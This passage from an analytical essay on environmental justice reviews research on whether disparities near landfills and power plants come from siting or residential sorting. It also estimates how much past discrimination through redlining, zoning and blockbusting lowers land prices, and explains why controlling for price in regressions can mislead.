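Suppose 1,000 white residents live near a new landfill and another 1,000 live further away. Ten years later, 900 live near it and 1,100 live further away. Leaving aside births, deaths and moves in or out of the city, 100 more people moved away from the landfill than towards it. Perhaps 100 left and nobody came. Perhaps 400 left and 300 came, in which case 30% of the people living further away were willing to move near a landfill. The census totals are the same in both cases, although the reactions to pollution are very different. The problem gets worse with more neighbourhoods, because ten neighbourhoods have 90 possible flows between them but only nine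 independent changes in their totals.

Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2012), in *Meeting Urban Housing Needs*, blame this difficulty for the conflicting results of earlier research. They tried two ways around it in Los Angeles County, using plants listed in the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of industrial toxic emissions. First, they combined the usual population data with assumptions about how households choose homes. Second, they followed individual homebuyers and recorded their exposure to pollution before and after they moved.

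With the added assumptions, white residents were more likely than minority residents, particularly Hispanic ones, to leave polluted areas. In the homebuyer records, white buyers were also less likely to move into these areas. A conventional analysis had found no consistent sign of either pattern. The records leave out renters, who may have fewer choices.

The published version, *White Flight and Coming to the Nuisance* (2015), estimates how much each group would pay for cleaner air. It suggests that Hispanic residents may dislike cancer risk but be less willing to give up other things to avoid it. Banzhaf and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups largely to income inequality.

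Averages can also hide moves that pollution caused. Suppose three households near a landfill earn $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and three across town earn $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. The household earning $40,000 moves across town to get away from the smell. Average income near the landfill falls from $30,000 to $25,000, and average income across town falls from $60,000 to $55,000. A researcher who compares the two changes will find no difference and may conclude that the landfill had no effect.

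An influx of minority residents is ambiguous for a similar reason. Melstrom and Mohammadi (2021) point out in *Brownfield Remediation and Environmental Gentrification* that data on arrivals may not show that the newcomers left less polluted neighbourhoods. Without their previous addresses, nobody can tell whether their exposure rose.

Studies that follow totals therefore reach different results. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change* looked at changes from 1970 to 2000 around seven sites in the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and found little evidence of groups coming to the nuisance. Ho (2019), in the preliminary draft *Living near Trash*, compared city blocks within a mile of a rubbish site with blocks further away, and found that the white population of the nearer blocks fell by 11%. Mohai and Saha's finding that facilities did little to change their surroundings is also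 based on totals, so it is weaker evidence against market dynamics than it appears.

### A century of power plants

Most siting studies begin with the 1970 census. In *The Social Lifecycle Impacts of Power Plant Siting*, Clay, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues (2025) combined records of American fossil-fuel plants from 1900 to 2020 with census figures from 1870 onwards to see which counties got their first plant in each decade. The journal version, *The Social Life Cycle Impacts of Power Plant Siting* (2026), has the same main results.

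They found little sign that companies favoured counties with larger Black populations. Plants went to populous, industrial counties with good access to coal. After accounting for such factors, the Black share significantly raised a county's chance of getting a plant only in the 1980s and 1990s. Even then, a Black share one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between counties, was associated with a chance about 2 percentage points higher.

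Clay and colleagues then compared counties with above-average and below-average Black shares. They estimated the gap in the two groups' chances of getting a first plant that would be expected from their population, industry, railways, coal and power lines. The remainder is the part of the actual gap that those factors don't explain. The table gives five of their twelve decades in percentage points, and a positive number means that counties with larger Black shares were more likely to get a plant.

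| Decade | Actual gap | Gap expected from other factors | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | +0.3 | +3.9 | −3.6 |
| 1940s | −2.3 | +2.5 | −4.8 |
| 1970s | +2.1 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| 1980s | +2.1 | −5.4 | +7.4 |
| 1990s | +4.5 | +8.5 | −4.0 |

Based on population, industry and the other factors, counties with larger Black shares should have been 3.9 percentage points more likely to get a plant in the 1910s, but they were only 0.3 points more likely. Companies built in these counties less often than the factors predict in ten of the twelve decades, and more often only in the 1970s and 1980s. Clay and colleagues speculate that the 1970 Clean Air Act and growing awareness of pollution led companies to build where they faced the least resistance.

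That explanation needs better evidence. The regressions point to the 1980s and 1990s, while the comparison of counties points to the 1970s and 1980s, so the two methods agree only on the 1980s. The 1980s remainder is also so large partly because, in that decade alone, the other factors predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

A negative remainder isn't necessarily a sign of fair treatment either. In the early twentieth century, a coal plant brought electricity and jobs, and local house prices rose when one opened. If companies passed over counties with more Black residents, they may have been withholding something people wanted. By the middle of the century, when the grid could bring power from elsewhere, the plants were lowering house prices. A plant could therefore become a nuisance decades after a company chose its site.

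The changes after the first plant opened look more like market dynamics. Clay and colleagues compared changes in the Black share of the population between counties with plants and counties that never had one. The share rose more in plant counties, by about 1.5 percentage points after three decades, an average of 4 points between 50 and 70 years after the opening, and 7 points after eight decades. The average Black share in plant counties ranged from about 8% to 13%. The whole increase came from counties with early plants. In counties whose first plant opened between 1900 and 1919, the difference exceeded 10 points after seven decades, while counties that got their first plant after 1960 showed no clear change.

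Clay and colleagues write that the plants "led to" these increases, but their evidence is not strong enough to show that people moved because of the plants. Between 1910 and 1970, millions of Black Americans left the South, mostly for northern industrial cities, where the early plants were. Counties that got their first plant in the 1900s had about 252,000 residents on average, against about 14,000 in the comparison counties. The Black share had followed similar paths in both groups before the plants opened, but for the earliest plants that covers only the years before the migration began. Allowing for different trends in each region made little difference, but it still meant comparing northern industrial cities with the farm counties around them.

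Most of these migrants came for work, which was near the plants. White residents then left for the suburbs, for reasons that included pollution, crime, schools and hostility to Black neighbours. Separating those reasons would take individual records like those Depro and colleagues used for homebuyers.

The study also counts only a county's first plant as a siting decision. Counties that got plants early kept adding capacity for decades, and between 1940 and 1970 capacity grew most where the Black share was rising fastest relative to other counties. If a county got its first plant in 1910 and had become heavily Black by 1960, a company that built another plant there in 1965 chose a place where Black residents already lived. The study would treat that plant as part of the aftermath of the 1910 decision.

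County figures can also hide differences between neighbourhoods. A county that is 10% Black can contain a neighbourhood that is 80% Black with a power plant in the middle of it. Banzhaf and colleagues show that large industrial polluters in North Carolina are often in the richer counties but disproportionately in the poorer tracts within them. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how far populations shifted after plants opened. The same limitation applies to their siting results, so their conclusion that today's disparities "do not stem from inequities in initial siting decisions" goes too far. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that companies did not generally pick counties because of their Black populations.

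### When discrimination causes the sorting

Wichert's *Sorting or Siting* studies the effects of maps that the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew in the 1930s to grade neighbourhoods for mortgage lending. It uses machine learning to predict the grades that neighbourhoods in unmapped cities would have received, then compares how mapped and unmapped places changed. The maps increased racial segregation in both the short and long run, especially in low-income neighbourhoods. Heat and flood risk were not disproportionately concentrated in the affected neighbourhoods, and Wichert concludes that sorting rather than siting drives today's environmental inequalities.

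Companies don't choose where rivers flood or heatwaves occur, so a test using those hazards can't rule out that companies put landfills or incinerators in the neighbourhoods with the worst grades. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer sorting over siting as an explanation for who lives near such facilities.

If discriminatory lending maps changed where people lived, then residential segregation was partly a result of discrimination. The fact that residents came after a facility, or moved for their own reasons, does not make the outcome neutral if lenders had already limited where they could live.

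Such limits still exist. For *Housing Discrimination and the Toxics Exposure Gap in the United States* (2022), Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins sent rental enquiries through a major online housing platform in areas with significant sources of toxic air pollution, varying the applicant's name. For homes with low pollution exposure, applicants with Black or Hispanic names were 41% less likely to get a reply than applicants with white names. If applicants with white names got 50 replies from every 100 enquiries, those with Black or Hispanic names would get about 30.

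Because the researchers chose the names, differences in income or credit history between real applicants cannot explain the gap. The experiment measures only the first reply, not where people eventually lived. Renters can make up for some refusals by sending more enquiries, but those who have to move within a fortnight may run out of time and take a flat near a plant.

Economists often estimate how much households value clean air from where they live and what they pay. According to Cain, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, in *Recent Findings and Methodologies in Economics Research in Environmental Justice*, these estimates are significantly biased when the models leave out housing discrimination. If a family lives beside a refinery because landlords elsewhere ignored its messages, such a model treats the family as caring little about pollution. Depro and colleagues estimated that Hispanic residents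 were less willing to pay for cleaner air, but this may be partly because they could not get homes elsewhere.

Segregation can also raise the price of leaving a polluted neighbourhood. If clean neighbourhoods are mostly white and richer, a Black family that wants clean air also has to pay to live in a white area, which it may not value. Banzhaf and colleagues compare this to a tax on minority households' access to a clean environment. Cain and colleagues cite a study that followed residents for two decades and found that socioeconomic status, moves to the suburbs and the frequency of moves only partly explained racial differences in exposure to pollution.

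### Pollution that nobody knows about

The argument that poor households make the best of their circumstances also assumes that they know what they are accepting, which they often can't. In 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency had monitors for benzene and toluene in about 140 of more than 3,000 counties. *Inequality, information failures, and air pollution* (Hausman and Stolper 2021) gives this and other reasons to think that people usually underestimate pollution. One is that scientists keep discovering new harms. In 2008 the agency cut its limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the previous level. People can also overestimate risks, as they may with nuclear plants or cleaned-up waste sites, but Hausman and Stolper think that is less common.

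Hausman and Stolper show with a model of housing choice that ignorance about pollution can burden poorer households more, even when everyone is equally ignorant. Suppose the smell from a refinery measures 10 units next door and 2 units a few miles away, and an odourless chemical that nobody knows about follows the same pattern. Richer households pay to get away from the smell and so also avoid 8 units of the chemical. Poorer households stay for the cheaper rent and are exposed to all 10.

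The lower rent compensates residents for the smell at most, not for pollution they don't know about. In Hausman and Stolper's model, poorer households breathe more pollution in total and more of this hidden pollution. In the simplest version, they also lose more welfare from the missing information, though this result does not hold under every set of assumptions. The model sorts households by income, not race. If one racial group is poorer, or landlords elsewhere turn its members away, they would be exposed to more of the hidden pollution too.

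When pollution is hidden, house prices can also understate the harm to residents. Hausman and Stolper cite research suggesting that home prices near the most toxic plants changed after the government added new industries to the Toxics Release Inventory in 2000. An optimizer using the earlier prices would have relied on figures from before buyers learned about the emissions.

### How one facility makes the next one cheaper

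Suppose the city in the landfill example needs four facilities instead of one, each neighbourhood has room for all four, and each new facility lowers the price of nearby land by 10%. If nothing else changes, the optimizer's calculation develops like this.

| Facility | Land near A | Total at A | Total at B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.00m | $11.00m | $11.50m | $0.50m |
| Second | $3.60m | $10.60m | $11.50m | $0.90m |
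| Third | $3.24m | $10.24m | $11.50m | $1.26m |
| Fourth | $2.92m | $9.92m | $11.50m | $1.58m |

Suppose officials overrule the optimizer once and put the first facility at B. Land there falls from $6.00m to $5.40m, so the total at B becomes $10.90m, $0.10m less than at A. The optimizer then picks B for the second facility, and B's advantage grows from there. In this example, whichever neighbourhood gets the first facility also gets the other three.

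An analyst who examined only the later choices would find a real price difference behind each one. But if officials originally chose A because they could ignore its residents' objections, that discrimination would determine the next three sites through price alone. The part of the price difference that came from the first facility would be an inherited cost, and the analyst would need the record of that first decision to identify it.

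Not every facility sets off this cycle. The early power plants raised local house prices, which would have made the next plot more expensive. A fall in house prices may not lower the price of an industrial plot by the same amount, and companies may compete for land that already has the right zoning. An optimizer can still respond to falling house prices if its users enter an average land value for the whole area, as the Louisiana pipeline researchers did with estimated values. The fall would then count as a saving on land, even if the industrial plot cost as much as before.

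Closing the facility may not reverse the effect. Banzhaf and colleagues explain that when richer residents leave, shops, schools and public services can decline with them, so prices may stay low after a clean-up. People may also still think of the place as dirty. Cain and colleagues cite research in which temporary industrial and coal pollution explained up to 20% of neighbourhood sorting 40 years later. An analyst checking Site A's price should therefore look for closed facilities as well as operating ones.

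The cost and the disparity can also have different causes. Suppose a waste depot opened near Site A in 1995 because a railway ran past it, when the area was 30% Black. The smell lowered land prices by as much as it would have anywhere, so its effect on the price is a neutral cost. Landlords in cleaner districts then ignored enquiries from Black renters, and by 2020 the area was 70% Black. If the landlords' discrimination did not affect the land price at Site A, the optimizer would still pick that site for the new landfill after the price was corrected for discrimination. Yet discrimination would explain why most of the people living beside the landfill were Black.

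## How much past discrimination does a land price contain?

Site A's owner will take $4.0m because nobody has offered more. The price therefore depends on whatever has kept other buyers away, limited what they could borrow or restricted what they could build. Some of these constraints are neutral, but people created others to keep Black families in particular places, or to keep money out of the places where they lived. It is fairly easy to show that discrimination affects prices, but much harder to say by how much, and sometimes even whether it raised or lowered them.

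### How discrimination gets into a price

*The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least nine American cities, including Atlanta, Baltimore and St. Louis, passed laws in the 1910s that zoned neighbourhoods by race. The Supreme Court ruled against Louisville's law in 1917. White owners then relied on covenants, deed clauses that barred owners from selling to Black families. Courts enforced these covenants until 1948. Such rules could make housing in Black districts more expensive, because a growing population had to compete for the few homes open to it.

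Refusing credit has the opposite effect and lowers prices. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured lenders against mortgage defaults. By 1949 it insured the mortgages on a third of newly built American homes. In its first manual, the FHA told staff to mark down areas that "undesirable racial or nationality groups" might enter. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, explain that the resulting fall in prices can make a neighbourhood deteriorate, because owners have little reason to repair houses that are worth less than they would cost to build.

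Buyers can also avoid an area because they expect other buyers to avoid it. A 1923 real estate textbook endorsed by an official of the national realtors' association taught that one Black family could depress values on a white street. The association's 1924 code of ethics barred members from bringing in residents who would lower property values. If enough appraisers, lenders and buyers act on such a belief, prices fall.

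City governments can lower land prices through what they build or fail to build. Buyers pay less for land on a street with no sewer, or near a bad school, and the price stays low until someone fixes the problem. Officials can also allow factories in one district and forbid them in another, and factories lower the price of nearby homes.

These causes overlap. A bank may refuse to lend in a district because the land is zoned for factories, and the city may neglect the district's streets because nobody there can get a loan to build. Researchers can usually estimate the effect of one policy or event, but they can't neatly divide a price among its causes.

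### Chicago's factory zones

Chicago passed its first comprehensive zoning law in 1923, after officials spent 18 months surveying existing land use. In *Race, Ethnicity, and Discriminatory Zoning*, Shertzer, Twinam and Walsh (2016) used that survey to compare districts that had similar buildings and industry but different residents. This let them account for the possibility that poor minority families had moved near existing industry and that the factory zones only reflected what was already there.

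They found that 26% of the city's census districts, which averaged about 1,200 people, included some land zoned for manufacturing. A one-standard-deviation increase in a district's share of Southern Black residents, about 13 percentage points, raised its chance of getting such a zone by 8 points. The same increase for first-generation immigrants, measured in standard deviations, raised it by 7 points. The ordinance also seems to have encouraged crowding. Among places on the margin between the two lowest density limits, a one-standard-deviation increase in the Black share made the looser limit 27 points more likely.

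Geography, existing land use and transport predicted where the map put manufacturing zones better than residents' race did, although race mattered much more in the part of the city near the Black neighbourhoods. The survey cannot show whether earlier discrimination had influenced where the existing factories were.

The researchers cite earlier work showing that strictly residential zoning in Chicago raised land values compared with mixed zoning. Districts that were zoned for factories because of who lived there missed out on that increase. A later paper, *Zoning and the economic geography of cities* (Shertzer, Twinam and Walsh, 2018), found that the 1923 zoning divisions are still visible in house prices and the location of polluting industry. Those divisions can still determine which plots are available for a landfill.

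### When discrimination raised the price

In *Racial Segregation in Housing Markets and the Erosion of Black Wealth*, Akbar, Hickly and colleagues (2025) studied city blocks that changed from all white to majority Black within a decade. To follow the same buildings over time, they matched about 592,000 addresses in ten northern cities between the 1930 and 1940 censuses, the first to ask about home values and rents. Their working paper describes the method (Akbar, Li and colleagues 2019).

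Black families who bought on a mostly white block paid about 28% more than white owners were paying there. By the time the block was majority Black, its homes were worth about 10% less than their original value before the premium. If a house was worth $5,000 in 1930, the first Black buyer paid $6,400 and later owned a house worth $4,500, a loss of nearly 30%.

Rents, by contrast, rose by about 50%. Landlords expected the buildings to lose value and charged tenants for the expected loss. A landlord who wants a 6% return on a $5,000 house needs $300 a year in rent, or $350 if the house will lose $50 of value each year. Crowding accounts for less than half of the changes. Landlords also gave steep discounts to white tenants who stayed, which Akbar and colleagues treat as direct evidence of discrimination.

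An analyst who judged the land's value by rents would conclude that it had risen, while one who used sale prices would conclude that it had fallen. The date of the valuation matters just as much. If a city had bought a house for demolition just after the first Black family arrived, it would have paid a price that discrimination had raised. Correcting that price would make the site look cheaper, so the optimizer would be more likely to choose it.

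The results also differed widely between cities. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, the 2019 version found that in cities that received many Black migrants, homes on changing blocks were worth 54% less by 1940 than homes on blocks that stayed white. In cities on the border between North and South, they were worth slightly more, while rents had risen by 86%.

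Federal lending rules probably had little to do with these changes. By the end of 1940 the FHA had insured only about 60,000 mortgages on existing homes across the ten metropolitan areas. The fall in prices is better evidence of what white buyers and private lenders did without federal help.

### The 1930s lending maps

The best-known estimates are based on the maps Wichert used to study segregation, which were made by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). The federal government set up the HOLC in 1933 to refinance mortgages that families could no longer pay. Between 1935 and 1940 its staff worked with local estate agents and lenders to map 239 cities. They graded each neighbourhood from A, the safest for lending, to D, the riskiest, which they coloured red. Race sometimes decided the grade. An appraiser in Tacoma, Washington, wrote that one red area might have been a low yellow, or C,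 without its Black and foreign residents.

Aaronson and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago compared homes within a quarter of a mile on either side of each line in 149 cities. Homes that close together have much the same access to jobs and transport. Comparing whole red areas with others today would prove little, since the red areas were already poorer when the lines were drawn.

Even so, in 1930, before the maps, homes on the D side of a line between D and C areas were already worth about 16% less than those on the C side. The researchers therefore drew a grid over each city to create comparison lines that no mapmaker had used. They gave the most weight to lines whose two sides had resembled the sides of a real line from 1910 to 1930, and used the change along these lines to estimate what would have happened without the maps.

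Along the real lines, the gap in house values grew to about 24% by 1980 (a difference of 0.27 in logarithms), then shrank to 8% by 2000 and 2.6% by 2010. Along the comparison lines, the gap started at a similar size but was close to zero from 1950 to 1980.

The estimated effect of the maps in 1980 is therefore about 27 points, but only 11 come from the gap getting wider. The other 16 come from assuming that the original gap would have closed, as it did along the comparison lines. I expect this part of the estimate to be too high. A comparison line can show a gap in 1930 by chance, because a few expensive houses happened to stand on one side, and a chance gap tends to shrink by the next census. Estate agents drew their lines where they knew of lasting differences, so those gaps were probably less likely to close.

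This worry is smaller for the real lines that seem to have been almost arbitrary, such as a street the mapmakers picked only to close off a shape. When the researchers used only the lines that were least likely under their model, the two sides barely differed before the maps were drawn, and the later gaps in house values were similar to the main estimates.

They also compared 27 mapped cities just above 40,000 people, the minimum size for HOLC mapping, with 26 unmapped cities just below it. House values and rents grew faster after 1940 in the unmapped cities. They found no such pattern around 25,000 people, where the mapping rule didn't change. This comparison doesn't depend on where the HOLC drew neighborhood boundaries, but it covers only about 50 small cities, so it can't give a precise discount for Chicago or Detroit.

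Aaronson and colleagues estimate that, across whole neighbourhoods, the maps account for about 40% of the difference in house values between D and C areas from 1950 to 1980. If homes averaged $70,000 in a D area and $100,000 in a C area, the maps would account for about $12,000 of the $30,000 difference.

The effect lasted longer along lines between C and B areas, where the gap was 7.5 points in 2010. Almost no Black families lived on either side when the HOLC drew these lines, so the lower price can't have been a penalty for Black residents already there. Mapmakers marked areas down for the "infiltration" of groups they considered inferior, which may partly explain the lower price, but they also marked areas down for old houses and poor transport. Even a precise estimate of the maps' effect on prices would therefore not isolate the effect of racial discrimination.

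### Did the maps change anything, or only record it?

Fishback and colleagues argue that the maps mostly recorded differences that already existed. In major northern cities, they found that over 95% of Black homeowners lived in D areas. However, 92% of the homeowners in D areas were white, and the white D neighbourhoods were better off than the Black ones. If mapmakers had downgraded Black neighbourhoods only because of race, some fairly prosperous Black neighbourhoods would have ended up in D, and the Black D neighbourhoods should have been better off than the white ones.

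They also looked for Black households clustered just inside the D side of a line, where a biased mapmaker might have moved the line to include them. Bias of this kind explains only 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas, because most of these households lived well inside those areas. This estimate covers who ended up in D areas, not how much lower prices became afterwards.

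House prices were already 9% lower on the D side in 1930, and they fell relative to the C side over the next decade. The HOLC had made about 90% of its loans before it began mapping, and 4.5% of its loans went to Black households, compared with 2.6% of other lenders' loans. The FHA had its own maps and relied little on the HOLC's.

Historians disagree about how many lenders saw the HOLC maps. Aaronson and colleagues accept that this may never be settled, and say their estimates combine the effects of both agencies wherever the agencies drew the same lines. In Chicago, the only city they could check, about 82% of residents lived in areas with the same grade on both maps.

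The disagreement matters less for a land price than for the history of the HOLC. If the FHA or private banks depressed prices in an area, the low price is an inherited cost, whoever drew the map. Fishback and colleagues attribute the 1930 differences to decades of discrimination in jobs, schools and housing, so in their account much of the discrimination came before the maps.

Counting only the change after the maps as discrimination leaves out any effect discrimination had already had on prices by 1930, but counting the whole gap also includes the effects of the houses' age and anything else that would have made the area cheaper anyway.

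### After the maps

In the 1950s and 1960s, estate agents in many cities frightened white owners into selling by warning that Black families were moving in, and then resold the houses to Black buyers at higher prices. This was called blockbusting. Hartley and Rose (2023), in *Blockbusting and the Challenges Faced by Black Families in Building Wealth*, identified 681 census tracts in 35 cities where it happened. By 1980, house values in those tracts were about 13% lower than in similar tracts next door.

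In individual sales traced in Edmondson Village, a Baltimore neighbourhood, middlemen added 55% on average, so a house they bought for $10,000 would have sold to a Black family for $15,500. About 17% of the families who bought from middlemen lost their homes to foreclosure, against 2% of those who bought directly from the previous residents. The same house could therefore have two recorded prices within months, the first lowered by the seller's fear and the second raised by the buyer's lack of other options.

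The 13% probably understates the total effect. Hartley and Rose may have missed some blockbusting, which would put affected tracts in the comparison group. Neighbouring tracts were also changing. In Chicago, the Black share rose from about 3% to 97% in the blockbusting tracts between 1950 and 1980, and from about 3% to 53% in the neighbouring tracts. From 1960 to 1980, house values fell by about 31% in the blockbusting tracts and 16% in the neighbouring ones. The method counts only the difference, so it leaves out any part of the neighbouring tracts' fall that came from white buyers avoiding them.

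Appraisals may help preserve price discounts caused by past discrimination. To value a house, appraisers usually look at recent sales of similar houses nearby. If discrimination lowered those prices, the new valuation will also be low, even if the appraiser has no prejudice. Banks lend against the valuation, so a buyer who wants to offer more must cover the difference in cash. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, includes the "consistent devaluation of homes in black neighborhoods" among the things that limit Black families' wealth. A gap in average prices doesn't measure that devaluation, because the homes may differ in size, age and condition. Comparing similar houses helps, but the neighbourhoods will still differ in schools and shops, and discrimination may have shaped those too.

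### Power plants near low-graded neighbourhoods

If discrimination made land cheaper, facilities that need cheap land should have been built there. Cushing, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Historical red-lining is associated with fossil fuel power plant siting*, looked for this pattern using 8,871 graded neighbourhoods in 196 urban areas and about 3,300 power plants. For each neighbourhood, they counted the plants that were upwind and within 5 km. They compared adjacent grades because A and D areas were too different to begin with.

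D areas were 72% more likely than C areas to get such a plant between 1940 and 1969, 20% more likely between 1970 and 1999, and 31% more likely between 2000 and 2019. These figures allow for region and for plants that were there before 1940. In neighbourhoods with data on income, race and housing in the 1930s, allowing for those factors as well gave similar or stronger results, except for 1970 to 1999.

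This is good evidence that plants went disproportionately to places that lenders had marked as bad risks. It doesn't conflict with the county-level findings of Clay and colleagues, because a company could choose a county for its coal supply and then a low-graded neighbourhood within it.

Cushing and colleagues had no data on land prices, so they don't know whether companies wanted cheap land, weak opposition, or something else that low-graded areas had. More seriously, they had no data on other industry in the 1930s. *Redlining, Community Wealth, and Air Pollution* (2026) notes that mapmakers considered nearby polluting industry when they graded an area. In Chicago, for example, the 1923 zoning law could have put factories in a Black district, the factories could have led mapmakers to grade it D in the 1930s, and the industrial zoning could have brought a power plant in the 1950s. The D grade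 would then predict the plant without having caused it, though discrimination in the zoning would have led to both.

The result also depends on the distance used. When the researchers counted plants within 10 km instead of 5 km, the difference between D and C areas appeared only for 1940 to 1969. One plant can also be upwind of several neighbourhoods, so the 8,871 neighbourhoods provide fewer than 8,871 independent pieces of evidence.

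Zhou, Yang and Reich (2026), in *Estimating the causal effect of redlining on present-day air pollution*, tried to adjust for unrecorded conditions. They assumed that 1940 unemployment, rents and the Black share of the population all reflect an unmeasured level of wealth, which they estimated for each area and adjusted for. They also adjusted for unmeasured influences that vary smoothly across a city. Redlined areas still had notably more nitrogen dioxide in 2010, but the difference in fine particles was weaker. This method improves on a simple comparison, but most of the redlining maps were drawn before the 1940 census, so the census data may partly reflect the maps' effects. The adjustment could also miss the influence of old factories that took up only a block or two.

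### Costs that would exist anyway

Much of the difference between two land prices usually has nothing to do with discrimination. A steep plot costs more to build on, and a plot beside a railway saves money on every tonne that arrives. Cushing and colleagues point out that water, transport and the local workforce influence where power companies build. Shertzer and colleagues found that such features predicted Chicago's zoning better than race did, though race clearly mattered there.

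The cost of a physical feature isn't always neutral. Suppose Site A floods every ten years, and that this takes $1.0m off its price. If it floods only because it lies beside a river, the discount is neutral. If it also floods because the city built a flood wall in the 1950s that protected only the white side of the river, part of the discount is inherited from past discrimination, even though an engineer would describe the flooding the same way in both cases.

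A nearby highway junction makes a site cheaper to serve but makes the homes beside it less pleasant to live in. Fishback and colleagues and Cushing and colleagues both list the routing of interstate highways among the causes of harm to Black neighbourhoods. Where officials chose a route in order to harm a Black neighbourhood, both the lower transport cost and the lower land price would be results of past discrimination. Elsewhere, officials may have chosen the route because of the terrain, for example to follow a valley.

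Contaminated soil can lower a land price by roughly the cost of cleaning it up. Whether that discount is neutral depends on how the pollution got there. A rail yard may have been built before anyone lived nearby, or it may have expanded into a Black district because the residents had no say. Connections to the electricity grid can also reflect past discrimination. If power companies put plants near low-graded neighbourhoods, these places may now have strong connections, which would make them cheaper for the next facility that needs a lot of power.

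Determining how much past discrimination a land price contains requires local records, such as zoning hearings, highway plans or the city's spending on drains, rather than a national average. These records may not exist for every plot.

### A range for the discount

The estimates that come closest to a usable discount are all for homes.

| Study | Comparison | Year | Difference in house values |
|---|---|---|---|
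| Akbar and colleagues | Blocks that became majority Black, against their value before the change | 1940 | about 10% lower |
| Aaronson and colleagues | D side of a line, against C side | 1980 | about 24% lower |
| Hartley and Rose | Blockbusting tracts, against similar tracts next door | 1980 | about 13% lower |
| Aaronson and colleagues | D side of a line, against C side | 2010 | about 3% lower |
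| Aaronson and colleagues | C side of a line, against B side | 2010 | about 7% lower |

Adding these estimates together would be wrong, because the same street could have had a D grade in 1937 and blockbusters in 1960. The more recent figures are a better guide to today's prices, and they suggest a discount of 3% to 7% from the lending maps alone. Allowing for sampling error, the 3% could be anything from almost nothing to about 5%. But the figures leave out zoning, highways, neglected services and whatever happened before 1930. A cautious analyst might therefore test discounts from 3% to 25%, remembering that discrimination raised prices in some places and years.

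Estimating the discount on land from the discount on houses adds more uncertainty. Suppose a house is worth $200,000, of which $50,000 is the land, and discrimination lowers the total by 10%, or $20,000. If buyers are avoiding the location and the building is in good repair, the whole loss falls on the land, which is worth 40% less. If the house lost value because the owner couldn't get a loan to fix the roof, the land may have lost no value. Aaronson and colleagues think neglected maintenance was an important part of what happened, so neither extreme is likely to be right.

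The evidence applies even less directly to industrial plots. Waste companies and warehouse firms never needed FHA mortgages, and their competition for industrial land may have kept its price up.

For Site A, discounts of 3% and 25% would put the price without discrimination at about $4.1m and $5.3m. The best way to narrow that range would be to compare recent sales of vacant industrial plots on either side of an old lending line in the same city, with similar flood risk and rail access. Few cities will have enough of these sales for a precise estimate, but even a handful would be more relevant to a landfill than a national average for houses.

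## What does it show when a disparity disappears after controlling for cost?

Few cities can measure the discount on a plot directly, so researchers usually put the land price, or a proxy for it, into a regression alongside race and check whether race still predicts where facilities go, as Mohai and Saha did with property values. This compares places where land costs the same. If race no longer predicts location, companies may well have chosen sites for their cheap land, but discrimination may still have played a part, because the regression doesn't show why the land was cheap.

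### From race to price to site

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. The landfill's diagram starts with the racial make-up of a neighbourhood. Banks refused to lend there because of who the residents were, so an arrow runs from racial make-up to past discrimination. Another runs from past discrimination to the land price, and another from the price to the choice of site. Flooding and distance from town also have arrows into the price. If planners pick a site because its residents are Black, the diagram needs one more arrow, straight from racial make-up to the choice.

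The land price is a mediator, a variable on the causal path between a cause and an outcome. Comparing plots with the same price removes every effect on the choice that runs through the price. Flooding and redlining both affect the price, so the regression can't remove the effect of one and keep the effect of the other.

Suppose a city considers 200 plots over the years, half in mostly Black neighbourhoods and half in mostly white ones, and each plot has either a low or a high price.

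| | Plots in Black neighbourhoods | Sites picked there | Plots in white neighbourhoods | Sites picked there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| High price | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 17 | 100 | 8 |

Black neighbourhoods get 17 facilities and white ones get 8, a gap of 9 percentage points. But planners pick 20% of the low-priced plots and 5% of the high-priced ones in both kinds of neighbourhood, so the race coefficient is exactly zero when the regression includes price.

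Two different histories could have produced this table. In one, the Black neighbourhoods are further from town, and the whole gap comes from a neutral cost. In the other, 30 of their 80 low-priced plots would have had a high price if banks had lent there. Those neighbourhoods would then have had 50 plots at each price and, with planners picking at the same rates, would have got 12.5 facilities on average instead of 17. In that case, past discrimination accounts for 4.5 points of the 9-point gap. The race coefficient is zero under both histories, so a zero is evidence only against a direct effect of race on the planners' choices.

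### When the control distorts what is left

Even that evidence can mislead if an unrecorded factor affects both the price and the choice. Suppose land beside a rail yard is cheap because of the noise, and waste companies like it because trains can deliver the waste. A researcher who has prices but no map of the rail yards compares 100 cheap plots in white neighbourhoods with 100 in Black ones. All the plots in the white neighbourhoods are cheap because they are beside a rail yard. In the Black neighbourhoods, 50 are beside a yard and the other 50 are cheap because banks refused to lend.

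Suppose white and Black neighbourhoods each have 100 cheap plots, and that all of the plots in the white neighbourhoods but only 50 of those in the Black ones are beside yards. A company that ignores race picks 12% of the cheap plots beside yards and 4% of the others. It builds 12 facilities in the white neighbourhoods and 8 in the Black ones, so it seems to be avoiding Black neighbourhoods. Now suppose the company prefers to build near Black residents, which adds 4 percentage points to the chance of picking each plot there. It picks 16% of the 50 plots beside yards and 8% of the other 50, so it builds 12 facilities in the Black neighbourhoods too. The race coefficient after controlling for cost is now zero, even though the company discriminates.

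An unrecorded trait that deters companies has the opposite effect. If the cheap plots in white neighbourhoods are cheap because they flood, the cheap plots in Black neighbourhoods will be drier on average. A company that ignores race will pick more of them and look prejudiced. Economists call a variable like this price a "bad control", because discrimination has already affected it. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) traces the concern to research on hiring, where workers' education and experience can reflect earlier discrimination. Leaving the price out is no better, since the regression's estimate of the effect of race would then include the effects of distance and flooding.

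### Explained and unexplained parts of a gap

Instead of reporting one race coefficient, researchers often divide the whole gap in two. The standard method is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after three researchers who published versions of it in 1955 and 1973. For the 200 plots, it takes this form:

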